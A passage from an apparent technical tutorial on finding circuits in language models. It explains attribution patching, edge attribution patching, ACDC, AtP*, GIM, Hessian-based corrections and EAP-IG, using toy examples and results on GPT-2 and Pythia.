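3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from there.
4. Record how much M changed, and repeat step 3 for the next component.

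Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one works the same way. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* used this direction to trace the IOI information through GPT-2 small, patching the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the patch restored the right answer only at the third name, which differs between the two prompts. During layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the effect moved to the last position.

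Each patch takes a forward pass. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so patching each one takes 156 passes for one pair of prompts. Patching each one separately at about 16 token positions takes about 2,500 passes, and patching every connection between components takes 32,491 passes.

### The gradient as a shortcut

To avoid these runs, hold everything else in the clean run fixed and treat M as a function of one activation. Let a be its clean value and a′ its corrupted value. The first-order Taylor approximation gives

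M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The left side is the result of activation patching, and the right side is the attribution patching score. An activation is a vector, with 768 numbers per position for a head's output in GPT-2 small, so the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′ for every component, one forward pass on the clean prompt gives a, and one backward pass from M gives all the gradients. Nanda published this method in 2023, patching from the clean run into the corrupted one and taking the gradient on the corrupted run.

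Every term has a counterpart in the formula for images, gradient × (input − baseline):

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored value | Pixel, x | Activation on the clean prompt, a |
| Baseline | The same pixel in a black image, x′ | The same activation on the corrupted prompt, a′ |
| Output | Class score | Logit difference, M |
| Derivative | At the photograph | On the clean run |
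| Score | (x − x′) · ∂S/∂x | (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a |

The two scores differ only in sign. The image score is how much the pixel added relative to the baseline, and the patching score is the change in M when the baseline value replaces the original, so a helpful component gets a negative patching score.

Choosing a baseline is easier here than for integrated gradients, because the model computes a′ on an ordinary sentence.

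Nanda estimates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as long as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. He still recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches.

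### Two exact estimates with the wrong sum

A toy model with two activations shows what the scores mean and what they leave out:

M = 3a₁ + a₁a₂, with clean values (1, 2) and corrupted values (0, 1)

On the clean run M is 3 + 2 = 5. The derivative with respect to a₁ is 3 + a₂ = 5, and with respect to a₂ it is a₁ = 1. The attribution patching scores are

a₁: (0 − 1) × 5 = −5  
a₂: (1 − 2) × 1 = −1

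Real patches give the same numbers as the gradient estimates. Setting a₁ to 0 lowers M from 5 to 0, and setting a₂ to 1 lowers it from 5 to 4. The estimates are exact because M is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. Where a softmax or normalisation layer makes M nonlinear in an activation, the estimate has an error.

The two scores sum to −6, but patching both activations at once lowers M from 5 to 0, a change of −5. Patching a₁ removes the whole product a₁a₂ and patching a₂ removes half of it, so the sum counts that half twice. Scores from single patches are therefore not complete in the sense of integrated gradients. Error in the gradient estimate is not the cause, since exact patching has the same property.

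Attribution patching can also count the same effect twice across layers. If one head's output matters only because a later head reads it, patching either head removes the whole effect, so both get full credit for it. Nanda notes that the scores of all heads in one layer add up to the score of that attention layer's output, but the scores of heads in different layers can't be added like this.

### Necessary and sufficient

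We can also patch in the other direction, putting clean values into the corrupted run, where M is 0. The gradients are then 3 + 1 = 4 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the scores are 4 and 0, both again exact. Patching a₂ has a small effect in the first direction and none in the second because a₂ acts only through its product with a₁, and a₁ is zero on the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

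| Third component computes | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| A or B | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

The saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is an "or" of this kind. At a clean input of (1, 1), both gradients are 0, and noising either input alone leaves y at 1. On a corrupted run at (0, 0), both gradients are 1, and denoising either input raises y from 0 to 1. A researcher concerned about redundancy can therefore sometimes find the missing components by taking the gradient on the other run.

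Real models have such redundancy. When researchers disable a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups make up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a noising experiment detects only the remaining 0.3. They think this is usually enough to notice the head, but it makes the head look much less important than it is.

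Denoising can also miss components, but for a different reason. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring only the head or one of the words leaves another necessary input corrupted.

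The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what a patch can find, in either direction. With "Mary and John … John" as the clean prompt, the options include:

| Corrupted prompt | What the patches can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it stands in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position, which stays the same |
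| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the components that matter for the task |

A component whose activation is the same on both prompts scores zero, even if it is essential. For example, the first corruption does not reveal the heads that make GPT-2 small predict a name at all. The result also does not show what any of the heads do on other text.

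### From components to connections

A list of important heads doesn't show how they work together. Head A may affect the output through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B adjusts the result. Patching A and B one at a time can give the same numbers in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to patch only the connection from A to B.

The residual stream makes such a connection, or edge, easy to define. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats the model as a graph in which a component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components with an edge to it, so each edge is one term of that sum. Patching the edge from u to v replaces u's output with its corrupted value in v's input and keeps the clean value everywhere else.

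Each head reads the stream three times, once each for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it moves. A head in the first layer can only read the embedding, while a head in the last layer can also read 143 earlier components. In total, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, with 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. Published counts vary a little with how the graph is defined.

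The score for an edge is the attribution patching formula with the gradient taken at the receiving end:

score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

One backward pass is enough because v's input is a sum. A small change to any term changes the sum by the same amount, so every edge into v shares one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) and 445 receiving inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the logits). One matrix multiplication at each token position computes all the edge scores from the 157 changes and 445 gradients.

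For example, suppose that the vectors have two coordinates, and that the gradient at the query input of a name-mover head is (2, −1):

| Sender | Clean output | Corrupted output | Change | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Head B | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole input | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

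The three edge scores add up to the score of the whole input. Head A supports the right answer through this connection, head B works against it, and the MLP layer scores zero because it writes the same vector on both prompts.

Nanda tried the edge version on IOI. The strongest edges into the values of one S-inhibition head, head 6 of layer 8, came from a duplicate-token head and two induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current word. That S-inhibition head's output acted mainly on the queries of name-mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found these same connections by hand, although Nanda describes the full set of edge scores as somewhat messy.

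### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned these scores into a method for finding circuits, which they named edge attribution patching (EAP):

1. Collect pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for the task, and choose a measure such as the logit difference.
2. For each pair, run both prompts forward and run one backward pass from the measure on the clean prompt.
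3. Score every edge, ignoring the sign, and average over the pairs.
4. Sort the edges and keep the top k as the circuit.

With 50 pairs of prompts, attribution patching takes 100 forward and 50 backward passes. Patching each of the 32,491 edges on 50 prompts would take about 1.6 million forward passes.

Because step 4 ignores the sign of the scores, it can keep edges that lower the logit difference. GPT-2 small has "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the right name. Syed and colleagues found that edges from these heads mostly had positive scores, meaning that corrupting them would raise the logit difference. Sorting by how much each edge helps would discard these edges.

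The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, so the user can choose the graph to suit the question. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses requests. It treats each attention layer as one node instead of separating the heads, which would leave only 325 edges on GPT-2 small. *MINAR* (2026) applies edge scores to graph neural networks, which take networks of nodes as input instead of text. Like *What Drives Representation Steering?*, it uses a version of EAP that averages gradients as integrated gradients does.

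### The comparison with ACDC

EAP was designed to replace ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a method based on real patches that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backward from the output. At each component, it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores the edge's clean value and keeps the edge in the circuit.

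ACDC normally measures the change with the KL divergence, which reflects how much two probability distributions over the next token differ and is zero only when they are identical. EAP has to use the task's own measure instead, because the KL divergence would make every score zero. On the clean run, the model's predictions are compared with themselves, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero.

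Because ACDC leaves rejected edges corrupted, it can find edges that EAP misses. In the earlier saturated network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the corrupted input, corrupting x₁ doesn't change the output, so ACDC rejects x₁ and leaves it at 0. Corrupting x₂ then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps x₂. ACDC therefore finds one of the two redundant inputs, depending on the search order, while EAP gives both a score of zero.

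Both papers tested their methods on tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand:

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Edges in the hand-made circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the right person | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17 | 262 |
| Docstring | Four layers of attention, no MLP layers | Name the next argument in the description of a Python function | 37 |

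A good method should accept the edges of the hand-made circuit before any others. To test this, one can loosen the threshold and plot the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random choice. Conmy and colleagues also tested a gradient method that scores whole components, adapted from a 2019 pruning technique. By their account, its formula is attribution patching without the sign.

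| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task's own measure | Gradient scores for components, task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

ACDC was the best of the three methods when it used the KL divergence. With the task's own measure, it did no better than chance or only slightly better on both GPT-2 small tasks, and the simple gradient scores beat it. One reason is that a search on the logit difference can find a circuit that scores higher than the full model by removing heads that work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues found that this search did not recover such heads, the negative name movers, at any threshold.

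EAP gives each edge its own gradient score. Syed and colleagues report that it had the largest area on two of the three tasks and that ACDC with the KL divergence won on the third. They could afford to compare EAP with exact patching of every edge only on the small Docstring model. They claim a higher AUC on average over the tasks, but they present the results as curves without printing the areas, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The difference in computation is clearer. An ACDC run on IOI took 8 minutes on a data-centre GPU when each head counted as having one input instead of three, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's forward passes grow exponentially with the number of nodes. In fact ACDC tests each edge once, so they grow roughly with the square.)

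The hand-made circuits are an unreliable reference, so a method that disagrees with them may be right. Wang and colleagues described how groups of heads connect, and Conmy and colleagues turned this into edges by linking every member of one group to every member of the next, which must include some links the model hardly uses. For Greater-Than, they left out most of the early connections to certain heads, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. The Docstring circuit is the most worrying case. The full model favors the right argument by an average logit difference of 0.48. When Conmy and colleagues corrupted everything outside the reference circuit's 37 edges, the difference was −1.6, so that circuit on its own favors a wrong argument. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58.

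Bau Lab's course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe ACDC's results as relatively poor and attribute its fame to the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and tested against known circuits. EAP inherits that framing and its weaknesses. It also shares a limit of ACDC's usual graph, which merges all token positions. In the Docstring model, one head does different jobs at two positions, and a single score for each of its edges can't separate them.

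Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the Docstring task. This is sensible because ACDC's real patches can correct wrong estimates for the edges EAP keeps, though not for those it has discarded. On the same task, EAP's scores agreed only weakly with the true effects of patching each edge (R² = 0.27), so accurate estimates can't explain why EAP did well.

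## When does the gradient estimate of a patch go wrong?

Attribution patching replaces the measure M with its linear approximation at the clean run, so it goes wrong where M is nonlinear between an activation's clean and corrupted values. In a transformer, the nonlinearity comes from the measure itself, the softmax in each attention head, the normalisation layers and the activation functions of MLP neurons.

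### A gradient of zero

If M is flat at the clean run, every score is zero, however much a real patch would change the output. This is the same saturation problem in language models that makes gradient heatmaps miss important pixels in image classifiers.

The KL divergence from the clean predictions is the extreme case, which is why EAP can't use it. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by 2, and a patch lowers the difference to 0. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.33, but the gradient estimate of that change is 0. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run avoids this, since the predictions there already differ from the clean ones.

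The log probability of the right token has a milder version of the fault. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, a patch that lowers the logit difference by 6 lowers the log probability by 1.61, while the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.06. The ranking on that prompt stays the same, as in a two-class image classifier, because every score shrinks by the same factor. But an average over many prompts gives very little weight to those where the model is confident.

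### Saturated attention

A softmax inside the model causes worse errors, because it shrinks some components' scores and leaves others unchanged. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for the important components that attribution patching misses. They worried less about false positives, since a researcher who checks the highest-scoring components with real patches will catch these but will never test a component with a low score.

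The experiments covered Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with each head's queries, keys, values and output scored separately at every token position. Many of the components that the gradient estimate missed were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights.

When only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of its score, and a sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. For example, if a patch lowers the sigmoid's input from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at the clean point is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

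Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax. They work out the attention weights that the changed query or key would produce, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to the weights. The linear approximation then starts only after the softmax. For queries, this takes one extra attention computation that pairs corrupted queries with clean keys. For keys, a shortcut avoids repeating the whole computation for every key, because a changed key alters only one score per query and the other weights keep their proportions. The shortcut reduces the computation to that of ordinary attention. The query and key corrections together take less computation than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B that patched a prompt about Barcelona and its country with activations from one about Beijing, the fix removed most of the misses.

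### Effects that cancel

A component can push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. When these effects partly cancel, a moderate error in estimating one of them can cause a large error in the total. Suppose patching a head lowers M by 5 directly, and a later layer responds by raising M by 4, so the true effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 24%, it gives 4.96 instead of 4, and the estimated total is −0.04, which is 1/25 of the true effect.

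GradDrop remedies this by setting the gradient through each layer's output to zero in turn and scoring all the components again each time. It then adds up the absolute scores from all L layers and divides by L − 1, because a component always scores zero when its own layer is dropped. In a 12-layer model, the head above scores −5 without the responding layer, 0 without its own layer and −0.04 in the other ten cases, which gives (5 + 0.4) / 11 = 0.49. That is large enough to flag the head for a real patch, but it no longer estimates the size of the effect or shows its sign.

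On Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons in particular. Two had direct effects of 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between indirect paths.

GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It helps less when estimates are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\*, which combines both fixes. For many prompts, they recommend recomputing the softmax for attention components and leaving neurons uncorrected.

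They judged methods by how many forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes for checking them. Plain attribution patching beat all the gradient-free alternatives, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* did better still. Its performance was notably worse on IOI when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

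### A bound on the missed components

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random sets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For every component, they compare the average effect of patching the sets that contain it with the average effect of patching those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect. If components interact, the estimate is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions, so a low probability keeps the error small.

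A t-test then checks, for each component outside the top 1,024 scores, whether its true effect could be as large as some threshold. The smallest threshold that the tests reject for all these components is an upper bound on the effect of any component the method missed, at a confidence level such as 99%. The test assumes roughly normal measurements, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that resampling the data might be more reliable, though it takes more computation. The bound covers only the effect of patching a component alone, so a component that matters can go undetected if it has a perfect backup.

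### When attention moves to a duplicate

Backups can exist inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output z with respect to the attention score at position j:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_j is the attention weight at position j and g_j is the derivative of z with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight hold the same information, their g values are equal, so the differences vanish and the gradient is close to zero, even if every g is large.

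Suppose a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are removed. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report finding it in all the models and inputs they examined.

The gradient is correct for the single patch here, because actually patching one score also has no effect. Recomputing the softmax after changing one key would therefore give the same answer as the gradient. But this does not mean that the score is unimportant.

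Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the same values as before, the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.0017. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the gradient rises to 0.019 because the third position, which holds different information, now has more weight. Edin and colleagues chose this modification by experiment rather than deriving it as an estimate of any particular joint patch.

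GIM also holds the denominators of normalisation layers constant and divides the gradient at products, as some LRP variants for transformers do. A constant denominator improves the estimate for some patches and worsens it for others. Kramár and colleagues show this with a toy layer that divides a vector by its length. If a patch turns the vector without changing its length, the constant denominator gives the exact answer and the ordinary gradient doesn't. If the patch only shortens the vector, the output stays the same, and only the ordinary gradient predicts this. They expect a constant denominator to mostly hurt when a patch is small compared with the residual stream, as it was for almost all the heads and neurons they studied. Edin and colleagues use one in GIM anyway, because they want to measure a component's contribution before the layer rescales everything else.

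### Half the curvature along the patch

A general account of the error comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation, g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, both taken at the clean run, the true effect of a patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching score. The second is half the curvature along the patch, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size if M is smooth. For M = x², a patch from 3 to 0 has a score of −18 and a curvature term of ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Their sum, −9, is the exact effect because the third derivative of x² is zero.

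For an activation of 768 numbers, H has 589,824 entries, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. Zhang and Wang compute this product with a second backward pass from the scalar g·δ. On Pythia-410M, this Hessian-vector correction takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching, which takes 0.8 seconds.

The correction also works when the gradient is zero. In the KL example, the curvature term is 0.21, so the estimate rises from 0 to about two-thirds of the true 0.33. It does much less for the saturated attention weight, where the curvature at the clean point is tiny as well:

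| Method | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Real patch | −0.88 |
| Gradient | −0.02 |
| Gradient and half the curvature | −0.10 |
| The same in five steps | −0.92 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.88 |

The five-step version splits the patch into equal parts and applies the correction at each intermediate point.

Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the attribution patching score gives a reliability score:

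R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g·δ|)

A value near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. R is 0.5 in the x² example and 4 for the saturated weight, so it can reveal a bad estimate that a single correction can't fix. On the IOI task, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's R of 1.32 clearly indicated that the estimate needed correction, which raised it to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th.

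R is only moderately good at detecting bad estimates in general. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The area under the detection curve was 0.70 (chance is 0.5). It was above 0.97 in each group when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

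### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual and Greater-Than tasks, the corrupted prompt replaces one token with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | IG, 10 points | GIM |
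|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run | 30.56 |
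| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | Not run | 89.50 |

A single correction reduced the error everywhere except on Pythia-410M's IOI task, where it doubled the error because the patches were too large. With five steps, the correction reduced the error there too.

IG here moves one head's activation from clean to corrupted while the rest of the model stays at its clean values. With 10 points, it takes 10 backward passes per head, the same as the five-step correction. The two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points.

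The paper's larger claim is that the correction scales to large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so IG takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. The single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the large models. Two passes per head instead of ten would still take about five GPU-days, so most of the saving must come from correcting all the heads with one product, as the paper's appendix describes. Such a product includes each head's interactions with all the others as well as its own curvature. In the toy model M = 3a₁ + a₁a₂, it would change the scores from −5 and −1, which were already exact, to −4.5 and −0.5. The new scores add up to −5, the effect of patching both activations together, but they are no longer the effects of single patches.

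The errors that remain are also puzzling. By completeness, IG for one head must converge to the exact effect of the patch as the number of points grows. But on the IOI task with Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. On the factual tasks, both IG and the five-step correction left errors of 32 to 64% on the smaller models. Curvature along the path can't explain an error that persists with finer steps. The cause may be limited numerical precision or a mismatch between the patch used to measure the true effect and the patch being estimated. The second-order analysis is most convincing on IOI, where the errors nearly disappear in several models.

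### Were the earlier fixes too local?

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP\* and GIM can't remove most of the error, because these methods deal with nonlinearity next to the patched component and the error arises in the rest of the network. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of M as a function of the neuron's input. Across three model families, the curvature of M through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

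This comparison is weaker evidence against the earlier methods than it seems. Neither uses that correction, and AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature. The formula that Zhang and Wang tested, ½ f″(z) δ², also describes the change in the neuron's output, so correcting M would require multiplying it by the derivative of M with respect to that output.

Their measurements on Pythia-410M suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a lot for neurons. The table gives the median error of the estimates, in percent.

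| Patched activation | Attribution patching | With the Hessian-vector correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Whole residual stream at one position | 45.4 | 13.6 |

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, so the two neuron rows differ only in whether the linear approximation includes that function. Leaving it out lowers the error from 35.2% to 4.3%, although the two rows come from different numbers of measurements. Kramár and colleagues scored neurons after the activation function for this reason, and doing so takes no extra computation. Head outputs and the residual stream have no such function next to the patch, so all the nonlinearity is downstream and the claim holds.

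The earlier methods also had different goals. Kramár and colleagues measured how quickly AtP\* could be used to find the most important components, and they state that they offer no evidence about the accuracy of its effect sizes. Zhang and Wang compared the errors in effect sizes on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for their correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which doesn't match the original. They also scored head outputs, whereas the original softmax fix applies to queries and keys.

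GIM had lower error than attribution patching in that small comparison but was significantly worse on 12 of the 13 larger tests of heads. Edin and colleagues designed it for joint changes and tested it on whole circuits and input features, so there is no reason to expect its scores to match the effects of single patches. Zhang and Wang accept that their result doesn't invalidate GIM for circuits. GIM is still a poor choice for estimating the effect of a single patch.

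### Learning the error from a few real patches

One can also measure the error directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components have the same sign within one prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, runs real patches on a small sample of components with high, middling and low scores, then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, it adds 0.03 to the score of every other component. It uses the rest of its patching budget to run real patches on the components with the highest scores.

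For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using all the patches on the highest-scoring neurons. The gain is modest because a shared shift can't correct a component whose error is much larger than the others'. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so averaging attribution patching over more prompts doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues used real patches on earlier prompts to estimate the average difference between each attention head's true effect and its score, then added this difference to the head's average score on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79%, and they project that the method recovers the compute spent on the initial patches within a few thousand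 prompts. If a head's error is large but changes sign from prompt to prompt, its average error is a poor predictor of its error on the next prompt, and the head needs a real patch each time.

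## How are integrated gradients and relevance propagation used to find circuits?

A circuit is a group of edges that work together, so a method for finding circuits only has to rank the edges well enough that a few hundred of them reproduce the model's behaviour while everything else is corrupted. It doesn't have to estimate the effect of every patch accurately. Researchers have adapted integrated gradients and LRP, which were designed to score inputs, to rank edges.

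### Circuit faithfulness

To test a circuit, run the model on the clean prompt but corrupt every edge outside the circuit. A component v then receives

input of v = Σ z_u (edges u → v in the circuit) + Σ z′_u (all other edges into v)

where z′_u is u's output on the corrupted prompt and z_u is its output in the current run. The current output can differ from the clean one, because some of u's own inputs may be corrupted. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run.

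Let m be the task's measure in this mixed run, b its value on the clean prompt and b′ its value on the corrupted one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put all tasks on one scale with

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run. On the IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80. The corrupted prompts replace the second "John" with a third name, which lowers the difference to 0.03. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 therefore has a faithfulness of 0.6. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

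The meaning of a middling score depends on the corrupted prompt, which sets the zero of this scale. In another of their tasks, the model names a capital's country, and the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. The logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with no preference for either country scores 0.52.

Syed and colleagues had judged EAP by its overlap with hand-made circuits, but that overlap can be high even when faithfulness is low. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0. The same procedure for Greater-Than gave 0.51. A single missing edge can cause this. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer is often essential, and a circuit without it may fail even if nearly everything else is right.

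### Blending two prompts

EAP misses an edge if the measure is flat at the clean run. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does, and call the method EAP-IG:

1. Run both prompts and store every component's output, a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Keep the token embeddings too, e and e′.
2. For k = 1 to m, run the model on the blended embeddings e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), and take the gradient of M with respect to the input of every component.
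3. Average the m gradients for each component.
4. Score each edge from u to v as (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (average gradient at the input of v).

With m = 1 the only point is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. A toy model with one activation shows what the extra points add:

M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), with a = 2 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one

M is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the true effect of the patch is −1. The gradient at a = 2 is 0, so EAP's estimate is 0. EAP-IG with five steps uses these points, if a is itself the embedding:

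| a | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4 and the change in a is −2, so the estimate is −0.8. Fifty steps would give −0.96.

Five steps take five forward and backward passes, however many edges the model has. Hanna and colleagues tried step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks. Two steps produced unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than, but every count from 3 upward gave similar, high faithfulness. They suggest that so few steps are enough, when image classifiers usually need 20 or more, because ranking edges may not require an accurate integral and because the clean and corrupted prompts are probably closer together than a photograph and a black image.

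The blended runs also make the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on the blends. Researchers can then score edges without designing a measure for each task.

An even simpler method averages just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. It did almost as well as EAP-IG, which beat it on only one of six tasks. In the toy model it gives (0 + 1)/2 × −2 = −1, which is exact only because the bend in the function lies halfway between the two values. If the clean value were 10, the true effect would still be −1, but the two-gradient average would give −5 and five-step EAP-IG would give 0, since all five of its points would lie on the flat part. Both are wrong, but the two-gradient average would at least be large enough to flag the edge. Most of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP therefore seems to come from using gradients from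 outside the clean run, not from approximating an integral.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

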